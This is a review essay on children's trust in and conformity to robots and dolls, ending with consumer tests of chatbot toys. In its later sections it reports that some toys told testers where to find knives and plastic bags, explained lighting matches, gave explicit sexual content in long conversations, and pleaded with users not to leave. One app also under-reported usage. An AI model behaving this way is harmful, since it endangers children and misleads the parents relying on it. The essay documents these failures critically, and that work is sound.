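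The label "human-like" also covered very different things. It included robots that showed emotion, actual people, and robots that made mistakes, on the grounds that errors make robots seem more human. One model estimated that errors raised competence trust by 1.8 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect. This estimate seems to rest on only two studies. Stower and colleagues report that one found no consistent difference and the other found that a robot lost credibility after giving a wrong hint. The estimate also contradicts most of the naming experiments, so it is safer to disregard it.

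The part of the negative result about behaviour is more believable. In the combined analysis, children's trust in a robot's competence was about 0.3 standard deviations lower when it behaved in a more human way, while its physical form had no clear effect. Stower and colleagues suggest that a human manner may raise expectations that the robot then fails to meet. A robot that chats like a person but can't follow a simple question would disappoint a child more than a talking box with the same fault. The researchers also suggest that children may associate a machine-like appearance with machine-like intelligence.

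Some researchers measured social trust by watching what children did, such as how much they told the robot about themselves or whether they revealed a secret to it. Others asked children directly, for example whether the robot could keep a secret. Stower and colleagues estimate more trust in the human-like condition on both types of measure, by 0.27 for behaviour and 0.12 for questions, but neither estimate is statistically reliable. These estimates do not support their statement that the type of measure tended to influence the direction of the effect.

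If the gap between 0.27 and 0.12 is real, it may be because the two measures capture different things. A chatty child can tell a robot a great deal without considering whether it will repeat it, while a direct question makes the child think about that. Stower and colleagues suspect that self-disclosure is an imprecise measure, since some children talk more than others. Overall, the evidence that human-likeness raises social trust is weak, and there is no good evidence that it raises competence trust.

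### What children believe about devices they know

Children attribute minds to machines even when nobody describes them as having minds. In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) interviewed 127 American children aged 4 to 11 about the voice assistant Alexa, the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba and the humanoid robot Nao. The children watched a video of each machine at work, lasting about 20 seconds, and then said whether it could do things such as think, feel pain or get upset. If they said yes, they rated how much: a little, a medium amount or a lot.

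On a scale from 0 to 3, children rated the mental abilities of Nao at 1.19, Alexa at 1.06 and Roomba at 0.66. Alexa has no face or limbs, so its speech probably accounts for much of its lead over the vacuum cleaner. Children attributed more physical and emotional experiences to Nao than to Alexa or Roomba, and did not distinguish reliably between the two household devices. They may therefore think a talking speaker has some mental abilities but not much of a body.

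*Kids Judge Alexa Smarter than Roomba, But Say Both Deserve Kindness*, from the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences, describes children's ratings of Alexa's mental and emotional abilities as high. The average rating of 1.06 is closer to "a little bit", although it covers a wide range of ages, and younger children gave higher ratings.

Children were much more protective of the machines than these modest ratings suggest. They considered it wrong to hit or yell at any of the three, with average scores between 1.84 and 1.95 out of 3, and the scores for the vacuum cleaner and the humanoid were similar. Their reasons varied. One 10-year-old said that yelling might break the microphone, and another said that the robot would feel really sad. Disapproval of hitting a robot is therefore poor evidence that a child thinks it has feelings.

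Another set of questions is more directly relevant to what children would expect from a caregiving robot. The interviewer described a machine doing what someone had programmed it to do, such as cleaning only the bedroom, and asked whether it had to do this or could choose to do something else. For each machine, between 54% and 58% of answers were that it could choose. The odds of this answer fell by about 37% with each year of age. A four-year-old who believes that a robot can choose not to follow its program may also expect it to use good sense in an emergency that its makers never considered.

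Beliefs about newer systems may not fade with age in the same way. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, children rated a "SmartBot" about as able to think and decide for itself as a person, Ms. Shelby, but less able to experience things. These ratings did not differ by age. The researchers suggest that when an AI has no physical presence, children may take longer to distinguish clearly between person and machine.

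### A chatbot with and without a parent

Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, measured brain activity in 23 American five- and six-year-olds as they made up stories with a chatbot called Fluffo, with a parent, or with both. Fluffo was an animated red panda on a screen, and GPT-4 generated its speech. Each child wore a cap that shone light through the skull to track blood oxygen at the front of the brain.

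Afterwards the children answered five yes-or-no questions on each of several abilities. On average they gave Fluffo 4.4 out of 5 for knowing and learning and 4.0 for seeing and hearing, but only 3.6 for emotions. Parents scored above 4.5 on every ability. The children who credited Fluffo with the most perception did not talk with it more or prefer it as a partner.

The brain recordings did vary with these beliefs. When alone with Fluffo, children who thought it could see and hear showed more activity than the others in a region that people use to work out what others are thinking (correlation 0.68, 18 children). When a parent joined in, children with this belief showed less activity there than the others (correlation −0.66, 17 children). Kim and colleagues suggest that a parent can explain odd replies and correct misunderstandings, so the child has less to puzzle out.

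That is plausible, but the recordings support it only weakly. The session with both partners always came last, when the children already knew Fluffo. Kim and colleagues also measured each session against the average of all three, so a child who was above average in one session had to be below it in another. The two correlations therefore partly repeat the same finding. Children with more activity when alone with Fluffo also tended to report being more scared at the end, but the researchers asked about mood only once, after the parent session, and few children reported much fear. The researchers did not measure trust, so the experiment doesn't show whether a parent's presence makes a child's trust better calibrated.

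### Moral judgments about robots

A child can care about a robot without trusting it, and the child's moral judgments give some idea of how much. In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five- and six-year-olds in Changsha, China, a version of the runaway-vehicle dilemma in which a car was heading for one or more characters and the child could press a switch to send it towards others. In one study, with 36 children, the characters had earlier kept or broken social conventions (local customs that an authority could change, such as queuing). In the other, with 38 children, they had kept or broken moral rules against harming or wronging others.

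The characters' past behaviour mattered far more than whether they were people or robots. Children diverted the car at least 97% of the time to save people or robots who had behaved well, but at most 32% of the time to save those who had behaved badly. Five-year-olds in the naming experiments similarly judged both robots and people by their record.

Children rated rescuing a person as more appropriate than rescuing a robot only when the character saved had hurt others. When the character sacrificed had also hurt others, the average ratings were 2.8 for people and 2.3 for robots on a seven-point scale. No such gap appeared for characters who had broken conventions, but the difference between the two studies was not statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether children favour people only when morality is involved. Each picture showed either people or robots, never both, so no child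 had to choose between a person's life and a robot's, which would have been a harder test of how much they valued each.

A well-known experiment with older children went further by having a robot plead for itself. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) introduced 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 to Robovie, a humanoid that talked about coral, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. A person secretly controlled it remotely. After 15 minutes, an experimenter interrupted the game and put Robovie in a closet while it protested that this was unfair and said it was scared of the dark.

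In interviews afterwards, 60% of the children said Robovie had feelings and 54% said it was wrong to put it in the closet. Almost all said it would be wrong to put a person there, and none objected to putting a broom there. Yet only 14% thought nobody could own Robovie. Belief in its feelings fell from 67% among 9-year-olds to 43% among 15-year-olds. Since every child heard the same protests, the experiment can't show how much the pleading influenced their answers. Toys that say they are a child's friend raise the same question with much younger children.

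Of the 90 children, 77% said that Robovie could be their friend, but only 57% said that they could trust it with a secret. Robovie also made a deliberate mistake by complimenting children on their orange shoes when their shoes were not orange. More than half did not correct it. When interviewers asked these children why, 37% said that they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward. A designer who watched only the children's behaviour could easily have concluded that these polite or embarrassed children believed the robot.

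### What a designer can infer

Giving a robot a story about its feelings will probably make children find it nicer, but it won't make the robot more accurate. Children of about eight seem to partly understand this, since they believe a robot described as thinking over one described as having feelings. Six-year-olds may not understand it, and may even think that having feelings makes a robot smarter.

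A designer doesn't need to describe a robot as having feelings to make it likeable. In both of Crean and Tasimi's rating studies, children wanted a robot described as thinking as a friend about as much as one described as feeling. Designers could therefore describe what a robot really does, such as remembering a lesson or answering aloud, without making it much less appealing.

Descriptions of intelligence need more care, because older children act on them. If a robot is advertised as clever, children may believe it on every subject, including those it often gets wrong. It would be better to tell families what the robot is good and bad at.

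## A doll that urged children to open a forbidden box, and robots that agreed on a wrong answer

A child who believes a robot about the name of a kitchen tool will not necessarily do what it tells her. Psychologists distinguish belief from conformity, which means changing one's answer to match what others say, and from obedience, which means doing what someone says because of their authority. To avoid an argument, a child may agree aloud with something she thinks is false. She may also put on a coat because her father insists, without believing that it is cold outside.

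Two small experiments published in 2018 tested what machines could get children to say and do. Little research has followed them. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) cites only these two experiments for its claim that children under ten tend to conform to robots.

### The doll and the box

In *My Doll Says It's OK* (2018), Williams, Breazeal and colleagues tested 40 children aged four to ten. Twelve met My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that looks and sounds like a toddler; 14 met an adult, and 14 met nobody. Cayla cannot move or see. The researchers operated it remotely through a phone app and did not show the children how until the end.

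Each child first watched five short videos on a tablet and answered a question in each about whether something was "OK or not OK". Two questions were about moral rules (teasing and hitting another child), and three were about social conventions (taking out a toy at snack time, standing up during story time and wearing a costume to daycare). The child then played tic-tac-toe with the doll or the adult, who had instructions to be silly and to lose at least half the games. Afterwards the child answered the same five questions, but this time the partner answered first and always said "OK". The partner did not argue if the child disagreed.

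Williams and colleagues found that, across all three groups, children switched from "not OK" to "OK" on 31% of the answers about conventions and 15% of those about moral rules. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016), whose procedure was the model for this one, had found a similar difference among 132 preschoolers who watched two other children give wrong answers. Conventions are probably easier to give up because they vary from one daycare to another, while no daycare allows hitting. A child who hears that standing during story time is fine may conclude that some daycares allow it.

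The adult's influence followed this pattern. Children who met the adult changed more answers about conventions than children who met nobody, but the difference on moral rules could easily have been due to chance. The doll's influence seemed to follow the opposite pattern, with a statistically significant effect on answers about moral rules (p = 0.033) but not on those about conventions (p = 0.142).

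Children who met the doll changed their answers about hitting about as often as their answers about costumes. The changes to moral answers probably stood out because children left to themselves seldom changed those answers. The median child with the doll changed neither of their two moral answers, so the effect came from a minority of a group of twelve. Williams and colleagues also made six comparisons between groups, which raises the probability of getting a significant result by chance. After a standard correction for this, the adult's overall effect would remain significant, but none of the doll's effects would.

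Some children may have changed their moral judgments to test the doll. A child whom the researchers call Jamie heard Cayla approve of teasing, stared at it and chose "not OK". When Cayla approved of the next thing too, Jamie looked at it again and chose "OK", then did the same for the next two questions, perhaps to see what the doll would do. Williams and colleagues cite research in which people broke social norms more readily near a robot, partly because they did not feel that it was judging them.

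The researcher then gave the child a box with a treat inside, asked the child to wait and not look in it, and left to fetch the child's parent. The researcher stayed away for five minutes unless the child opened the box or called out. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to look, at first only by mentioning a surprise in the box and wondering what it was. The next two prompts suggested that looking might be OK, and the last was "Look inside the box and let's see the treat."

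Only eight of the 31 children who did this task opened the box early, including six of the 12 who were with the adult. On average, children waited 3 minutes 51 seconds with the adult, 4 minutes 53 seconds alone and 4 minutes 58 seconds with the doll, so the doll's encouragement had no visible effect. Almost half of the children with the adult admitted by the end that they wanted to open the box, compared with one of those with the doll.

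### Why children scolded the doll

Some children told Cayla off. When the doll suggested that it would be OK to look in the box, a boy called Casey told the doll it was being very naughty and moved the box further away. He added that the researcher had told "us" to wait. He evidently thought the doll had to wait too, which would make it a poor judge of whether he could ignore the instruction.

Williams and colleagues suggest that such children saw Cayla as a younger companion who had not yet learned how to behave, which fits the doll's toddler voice. Most of the children were old enough to know that toddlers grab things they shouldn't, and many would have heard adults correct a younger sibling in much the same words. Seeing the doll as a toddler may also explain why it had little success with conventions, since a toddler is unlikely to know what daycares allow.

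A child could scold the doll and still like and trust it in general. Avery never changed an answer to match Cayla's and often told the doll it was wrong. Yet he later said that Cayla always told the truth, explaining, "She is a very nice doll." He may have been describing his social trust in the doll, while his behaviour showed little competence trust. Across the group, ratings of the doll's intelligence, truthfulness and lifelikeness did not correlate with how much the children conformed. But only ten or eleven children gave each rating, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant.

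The adult differed from the doll in almost every way. Williams and colleagues would have preferred to use a child, but thought it unethical to train one to mislead others. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of being a machine from the effect of seeming to be two years old. An adult who says it is fine to look might also have the authority to overrule the researcher, which no toddler has. Williams and colleagues expect a machine would have more influence if it looked or sounded like an adult, or if the child had known it for longer.

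The small sample also limits the result. Only eight of the original twelve children did the box task with the doll. Even if the doll could persuade one child in five, it would fail with all eight about one time in six. Williams and colleagues do not report a significance test for the box task, or say whether the two other children who opened the box were with the doll or waiting alone. The difference between the doll and the adult would be barely significant if none of the children with the doll opened the box (p = 0.04 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups), and not significant if one of them did (p = 0.16).

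The task also tested temptation more than obedience. Only the last prompt was an instruction, and it came from a doll that had no authority over the child and contradicted an adult who did. The parent was also about to arrive. The children's refusal is reassuring about toys that encourage mischief, but it is much weaker evidence of how children would respond to a machine that an adult has told them to listen to.

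### Three robots and a line

The other experiment used a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in 1951. Asch sat each student with a group of people who were secretly working for him, and everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. In 12 of 18 rounds, Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with them in 32% of those rounds, although the right answer was easy to see.

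In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues gave this test to 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school in Plymouth, England. Twenty-one answered alone, and 22 sat at a table with three Nao robots called Snap, Crackle and Pop. Each robot had its own voice and eye colour. The robots blinked, moved their fingers and sometimes looked at the child for a second and a half after answering, which the researchers intended as mild pressure. The experimenter made eye contact with the robots as if they were taking part too, and asked for answers clockwise so the child always spoke last.

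According to the University of Plymouth, children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots. Of the wrong answers children gave when the robots were wrong, 74% matched the robots' answer. In the six rounds where the robots were right, children did at least as well with them as alone, so the robots were not simply distracting them.

The children mostly gave the right answer even when the robots agreed on a wrong one. The robots did this 12 times for each of the 22 children, or 264 times in all. If the children were wrong 25% of the time, they made about 66 errors. About 49 of those errors, or 74%, matched the robots' answer, so the children followed the robots less than one time in five. Bruce Bower, reporting on the experiment for *Science News*, mistakenly wrote that the children agreed with three-quarters of the robots' wrong answers.

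Some of those matches would have happened anyway. Children who were alone made errors about 13% of the time, and since each round had two wrong lines, about half of those errors would have matched the robots' answer by chance. The robots therefore contributed about 12 percentage points, or between one and two extra errors per child over the 12 rounds, which is a real effect but far from children doing whatever robots say.

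Vollmer and colleagues also tested 60 adults. The adults conformed when three people gave wrong answers, but not when three robots did.

### What the line experiment left out

Justine Cassell, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in The Next Web's *Scientists just ‘proved’ that it’s easier to influence children with robots* (2018) that the adults in Plymouth faced either people or robots, but the children faced only robots. She said children might be influenced less by robots than by other children, or they might be influenced by everybody. In either case, the experiment would show nothing special about robots, only that children are easily swayed, which psychologists already knew.

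Earlier research makes this a serious objection. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* (Sun and Yu, 2016) describes an experiment in which 85% of three- to five-year-olds and 42% of six- to eight-year-olds deferred to three classmates who gave wrong answers about lines. Those percentages appear to count children rather than answers, so they can't be compared directly with the Plymouth results. But they do suggest that three classmates would have influenced children at least as much as the robots Snap, Crackle and Pop did.

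Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks a group with human peers. They left it out because it is hard to get several children to play their parts convincingly. Some researchers have avoided this problem by using optical tricks to show one child a slightly different picture from the others, so that the others can report what they see without acting. With that method, six- and seven-year-olds in the minority made more errors and tended to side with the majority. A similar setup could compare three children with three robots.

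Cassell also objected that a Nao looks and sounds like a child, so it isn't surprising that adults ignored it. Vollmer made a similar point in Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018), suggesting that children may be more likely to see the small robots as their equals. The researchers had adjusted the seating so that the robots' faces were at about the same height relative to adults and children, but the robots were still small. So nobody knows whether children and adults responded differently because of their age or because children resemble a Nao more than adults do. The doll experiment has a similar problem, because the person in it was an adult and the machine seemed to be a toddler.

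The number of robots matters too. Asch found that people conformed much less when even one member of the group disagreed with the rest. A family is unlikely to own three robots that agree with each other, and a brother or sister who says "that's wrong" could undo much of the robots' influence. *Who will you imitate?* (Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 72 Italian children aged 9 to 14, in which groups of four played a miming game led by a single Nao. When the robot mimed an action oddly, such as celebrating by slowly raising one arm and saying hurray in a flat voice, the children mostly ignored it and copied one another. They were more likely to follow the robot when the children who tended to move first had followed it.

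These children were older than the ones in Plymouth and already knew the Nao from an educational project about robots, which may have made the robot less impressive to them. But a single robot can sway even older pupils when it can argue. González-Oliveras and colleagues had 22 secondary school students work on a geometry problem with a robot that defended a wrong solution, even though all the students had already produced evidence for the right one. Three gave in immediately, eleven gave in after a debate, and eight held out. The robot used reasons instead of group pressure, so many of these students may have come to believe it.

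### Why a child may believe, conform or obey

The children in Plymouth may have gone along with the robots without believing them. People may conform to a group because they want it to accept them, which psychologists call normative influence, or because they take its opinion as evidence, which they call informational influence. Asch's test is meant to isolate normative influence, since anybody can see which line is right.

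A few of the extra errors that children made with the robots may have come from honest doubt about what they saw. Even alone, they made errors 13% of the time, so some of the lines must have been hard to judge. The experimenter had also told them that this was an "eye test", and a child who disagrees with three others in an eye test has some reason to doubt her own eyes. Vollmer and colleagues did not ask the children how well they thought the robots could see.

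One way to find out is to let children answer in private. Haun and Tomasello (2011), in *Conformity to peer pressure in preschool children*, tested four-year-olds in groups of four, and many gave an obviously wrong answer after the other three had done so. A second experiment found that the children had changed what they said in public but not what they thought. Sun and Yu report that the children conformed 31.5% of the time when they spoke aloud but only 9.3% when they pointed where the others could not see.

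Children also trust their own judgment when something depends on it. Sun and Yu describe three- and four-year-olds who sometimes repeated adults' wrong answer about which line was longest. When the same children had to pick the longest one to build a bridge for a toy rabbit, they relied on what they saw.

An audience can also change what children say about right and wrong. Lee and Song (2024), in *The influence of observers on children’s conformity in moral judgment behavior*, showed Korean three-year-olds pictures of kind acts such as sharing a toy, then a video in which three adults called most of the acts "not okay". Four of 15 children changed at least one answer to match the adults when only the experimenter was there, compared with ten of 15 when two silent women were watching. In a second experiment, two of 15 children conformed when the women wore headsets that stopped them from hearing,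 compared with seven of 15 when the women had the headsets around their necks. Whether the women could hear seems to have mattered more to the children than whether they were in the room.

The children who told Cayla that teasing was OK may likewise have said so only because the doll was there. Williams and colleagues did not ask the questions a third time with the doll out of the room, so nobody knows whether any child's opinion had changed.

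Sometimes a group does change what children privately think. In Sun and Yu's own experiments, children rated how attractive 90 faces were and then saw ratings they believed came from other children. Six-year-olds shifted towards those ratings when they judged the faces again half an hour later, and another group did so a day later, with no peers there to please. Five-year-olds showed no reliable shift. The shifts were small, and taste in faces is much easier to influence than judgments of a line's length, but they suggest that by six, children can come to share a group's opinion as well as repeat it.

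Obedience depends on different factors, probably including whether the child thinks the machine is entitled to ask, what it asks her to do, and whether someone with more authority has said otherwise. Opening the box meant defying an adult who had just left and would soon return with the child's parent, whereas repeating a wrong answer about a line broke no rule and carried no penalty. That difference alone could explain why the robots in Plymouth had some success and the doll had none.

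Children can be very compliant when they have no reason to refuse. In *Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!*, children playing a game with a robot followed nearly all of its suggestions. This is closer to cooperation than to obedience, so it is a poor basis for predicting what the same children would do if the robot suggested something forbidden.

A robot's designer therefore can't infer one kind of influence from another. A child may tell a robot her secrets even though she keeps correcting it, or repeat everything it says while believing very little of it. For safety, the most worrying case might be a child who knows that an instruction is wrong and follows it anyway. Getting better at tracking the robot's accuracy would not help her, because she has already noticed the mistake.

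### Who children think should be in charge

Children have opinions about when a robot should be allowed to tell them what to do. For *Who's the Boss?*, Pu, Rogers and colleagues (2026) held a 75-minute design session with 17 children aged six to nine. They asked the children when a robot should take control, share it or leave it to someone else, and how the answer changed if the robot was a teacher, a classmate or a mentee (a robot the child was helping to learn).

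The children generally resisted robot control, especially in matters that adults normally regulate and in those tied to the children's own skills or self-expression. They minded less when they felt less competent, which fits the way children choose informants. A child who is bad at something has more to gain from letting a robot lead.

The children saw robots as less legitimate authorities than people, yet they were more open to a robot's control when it could replace an adult's. Perhaps some of them would rather have a weak boss than a strong one. A six-year-old may suspect that a robot in charge of bedtime would be easier to persuade than her mother. Pu and colleagues' finding doesn't establish this explanation, but it would be worth checking before anyone takes a child's enthusiasm for a robot babysitter as respect for it.

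Children allowed a teacher robot to act on its own, but expected a classmate robot to behave as an equal and a mentee robot to defer to them. By these standards, Cayla was close to a mentee. It sounded younger than the children and lost its standing with them as soon as it proposed breaking a rule. A machine that an adult introduced as a teacher would start with much higher standing.

Research with other participants suggests the opposite. *A Matter of Height* (2025) describes an experiment by Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat in which people were more willing to follow requests from a robot presented as a peer than from one presented as an authority figure. Adults may resent being bossed about by a machine, while children are used to taking instructions from teachers. But the 17 children were imagining robots, and what they consider proper for a teacher robot is not the same as what they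 would do if one gave them an order. Avery's contradictory answers about Cayla show how far children's words and behaviour can diverge.

### A robot that a parent has put in charge

None of these studies tested the arrangement that matters most for a caregiving robot, in which a parent tells a child to do what the robot says and then leaves. In the doll experiment, the adult had forbidden the children to open the box, so obeying the adult meant refusing the doll. In Plymouth, the experimenter treated the robots as fellow participants and gave them no power over the child. Pusceddu and colleagues' robot led a game, but nobody had told the children they must copy it, and its role as leader was not enough to make them comply.

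Vollmer and colleagues come closest to the issue in their discussion, where they accept that the children may have deferred to the robots because the adult experimenter had lent them authority. They argue that this doesn't undermine the result, since real robots also belong to somebody and may pass on that person's influence. If they are right, a parent's backing could make a robot far more persuasive than its voice or face could. But it might not, since the children in Pu and colleagues' sessions firmly resisted robots in matters that adults regulate. Parents may not want to give a robot that much influence either. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), they were warier than their children of a robot that might become too directive.

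Researchers could test this safely. A parent would tell a child aged four to eight that a robot or a babysitter was in charge for ten minutes, or would leave without putting either in charge. The robot or babysitter would give ordinary instructions, such as to put some blocks away, and then a harmless one that contradicted a rule the parent had set, such as to open a box. Afterwards, someone else would ask the child privately whether the last instruction had been right. A child who opened the box but called the instruction wrong would have obeyed without believing it was right. A child who opened it and called the instruction right may have assumed that the parent's permission covered whatever the robot said.

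The experiment should also include a robot instruction about something the parent hasn't mentioned. Casey could refuse Cayla because the researcher had given him a clear order to the contrary. A parent who goes out can't leave orders for everything that might happen, so a child alone with a robot will sometimes have only the robot's instructions as guidance.

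## Talking toys tested in 2025 and 2026, and California's pause on their sale

Researchers controlled what the doll Cayla said to children, but many toys now on sale make up their own replies, so even their makers can't know in advance what a child will hear. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these toys with Hello Barbie, a talking doll that Mattel sold in 2015. Hello Barbie sent a recording of the child's voice to a server, which picked the most relevant of several thousand prewritten lines. The newer toys send the child's words to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can compose a new answer to any question.

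### What the toys told adult testers

Murray and colleagues wrote their report for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has long checked toys for lead and choking hazards. They bought four toys with chatbots. Grok, from Curio, is a stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12. Miko 3 is a small wheeled robot for ages 5 to 10, with a face on a screen. Kumma is a teddy bear from FoloToy, which gives no age range. The fourth toy, Robot MINI, could not keep an internet connection long enough for a full test.

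The testers were adults who set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no such setting. They asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, sometimes early in a conversation and sometimes in exchanges lasting ten minutes to an hour. They also told the toys they were leaving.

| Toy | Where to find dangerous objects | Longer conversations | When a tester wanted to leave |
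|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Gave a place for plastic bags but refused most other questions | Kept to its limits | Sometimes said goodbye, sometimes suggested doing something else together |
| Miko 3 | Gave places for plastic bags and matches | Lost track after a few prompts at most | Sometimes said goodbye, sometimes offered to come along or started a music video |
| Kumma | Gave places for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed sex in explicit detail | Said goodbye and that it would be there later |

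The toys often answered the same question differently, and Murray and colleagues present the replies as a sample. Their tests show what a toy can say, but not how often it would say it to a child. Because the testers were adults, the tests also don't show how children respond. A child might ignore the answer, ask a parent about it or open the drawer.

When a tester asked Kumma where to find knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block, and added that asking an adult for help was important. Its instructions for lighting a match seem more worrying, since many five-year-olds already know where the knives are. Owners can choose which language model Kumma uses. With one from the French company Mistral, it said that matches were for grown-ups, then explained in four steps how to strike one. The explanation ended with a puff "like a birthday candle", which a small child may well remember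 better than the warning.

Kumma's safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer. Early on, it tended to give a little information about a mature topic and then change the subject. In longer conversations, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, it described sexual practices in detail and raised several that the tester had not mentioned. One of these conversations had begun with the cartoon character Peppa Pig. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. A language model bases each reply partly on the conversation so far, so a series of answers that each go slightly further can make it more likely to go further again.

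Miko 3 may have avoided this problem because of its poor memory. When a tester told it his favourite colour and immediately asked what the colour was, it could not answer. But a toy can be safe without having a poor memory. Grok talked at length about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology, yet refused to discuss a Norse warrior's weapons. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask about sex as persistently as their testers did.

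Miko 3 and Grok sometimes discouraged testers from leaving. When one tester asked Miko 3 whether he could go, it made a scared face, moved its body as if shaking its head and proposed another activity. When another asked how it would feel if he left, it said it would be "very sad". That question invited an emotional answer, but other replies came without such prompting. When a tester simply said they were leaving, Grok replied "Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together instead.

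Miko 3 responded to "I want to play with my friends" by playing a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether Miko's designers had intended this. The word "play" may have started the video, as it might start music on a smart speaker, but the video could distract a child just as much whether or not it was deliberate.

Kumma had the weakest safeguards on knives and sex, but the testers did not report that it discouraged them from leaving. A parent who checks only for rude or dangerous answers could therefore choose a toy that is harder for a child to put down.

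Parents may also overtrust the controls that come with a toy. Miko's app showed 19 minutes of use in a week when the testers had used the robot for more than an hour. The testers then paid for a subscription and set a daily limit of 30 minutes, but the robot kept working after that because the limit applied only to children's features in the phone app. Curio's app did better, providing full transcripts that the testers found reasonably accurate.

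### The tests of 2026

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its November 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes two that did badly, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny. Both gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, and their safeguards weakened as conversations continued. The panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, suggested several places to look for plastic bags and added, "Let's try checking those spots."

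That last remark resembles Cayla's suggestion to look inside the forbidden box. Most children resisted that suggestion, but an adult had just told them not to look. A child who asks a toy about plastic bags may have had no such instruction.

FoloToy suspended sales after PIRG's 2025 tests, and its bear, Kumma, did better in 2026, cutting off inappropriate conversations even when they were long. Alilo promised a detailed review after PIRG criticised its bunny in 2025, but a year later the bunny still gave explicit answers. PIRG tested different sets of toys in the two years, so its results can't show whether talking toys in general became safer.

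Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, found similar problems. It tested the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) and judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate for children. That share depends heavily on what the testers chose to ask, so it doesn't show how often a child would hear such outputs in ordinary use.

### Children who played with the toys

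UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes two play sessions in which University of Washington researchers gave three Curio toys to eight children aged 6 to 11. The children also drew comics about what might happen if they kept playing. The university published the account in September 2026, but the sessions took place the previous summer.

The children began with questions such as "What is your name?" and tickled the toys' toes to see whether they would react. The toys didn't, which disappointed the children, but they were delighted when one toy said its favourite number was seven. The toys often failed to answer more complicated questions. One child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The children eventually called the toys ugly and evil, and joked about throwing them in the ocean.

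The children's annoyance is some evidence that not every child will trust a talking toy. But they were reacting to obvious failures, much as children in the naming experiments noticed when a robot called a ball a book. They might still have believed a fluent, false answer about dinosaurs. If toys get better at listening, children may be annoyed less often but still hear mistakes they can't detect.

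The setting may have mattered too. Researchers had invited the children to reflect on the toys, and eight children together can encourage one another to be rude to a plush toy rocket. A four-year-old alone with it at bedtime might behave differently. Most of the age range in these sessions was also above preschool age, while companies market many of the toys to preschoolers.

*Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) describes a study in which University of Cambridge researchers watched 14 young children play with one of the leading toys. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, cheerfully described itself as a happy bot and invited the child to pick another topic. An adult would probably blame a bad microphone, but a three-year-old might think that the toy had heard and did not care, or that it didn't talk about sadness.

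These two studies show how a few children behaved over a short time. Neither estimates how much children believe what such toys tell them, or what happens after months of use.

### Toy behaviour that invites overtrust

The experiments on robots and people suggest why some of the toys' behaviour could lead children to trust the toys too much. All four toys in PIRG's 2025 test presented themselves as friends. A card in Miko 3's box began "Dear best buddy", and Kumma's default greeting described the toy as "your best AI friend". Robot MINI produced only one line, in which it called the tester "my buddy".

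The advocacy group Fairplay makes this friendliness central to its case against the toys. In *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids* (2025), it says they are designed to communicate like a trusted friend. Fairplay's programme director, Rachel Franz, warned of "false trust and friendship" in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

When a toy calls itself a friend, it gives a child no evidence that it knows anything, so the claim should at most affect the child's social trust in it. But young children often expect nice people to be knowledgeable, and they may expect the same of a friendly toy. The experiments on anthropomorphism give only weak support for this, and none of the toy tests measured it.

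Confident answers are a more direct problem, because the toy sounds the same whether it is right or wrong. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a tester asked it to dance, it explained how players of that game celebrate with a dance move. Its screen showed the words it had heard, but this would help only a child who could read. TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* reports that a teddy bear in a BBC investigation apparently misheard a question about how babies are made and replied that it couldn't help with killing.

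A toy that says it doesn't know something may help children calibrate their trust. Grok often said it wasn't sure, and Miko 3 often suggested asking a grown-up. But Grok also seems to have said "I'm not sure" to avoid subjects Curio had forbidden. If a toy gives the same answer when a subject is forbidden as when it lacks the information, a child can't tell from that answer where the toy is unreliable.

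A toy that remembers details about a child can seem to know them. Curio's toys remember conversations and personalise their responses, according to UW News, and parents can enter a child's interests in the app. A girl whose toy brings up dinosaurs may not realise that her father selected them from a list. She might also take the toy's memory as a sign that it is clever, though a toy that remembers she likes dinosaurs can still be wrong about what they ate.

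A toy's plea to stay appeals more to a child's kindness than to her beliefs about facts. American children aged 4 to 11 thought it was wrong to yell even at a robot vacuum cleaner, so some would probably hesitate to leave a toy that said it would be sad. If a child stays because she thinks the toy will suffer, she is overtrusting what it says about itself. But she could also stay out of politeness, or because the next game sounds fun. Researchers could separate these reasons by having the same toy plead with some children and say a plain goodbye to others, then asking the children why they stayed or left.

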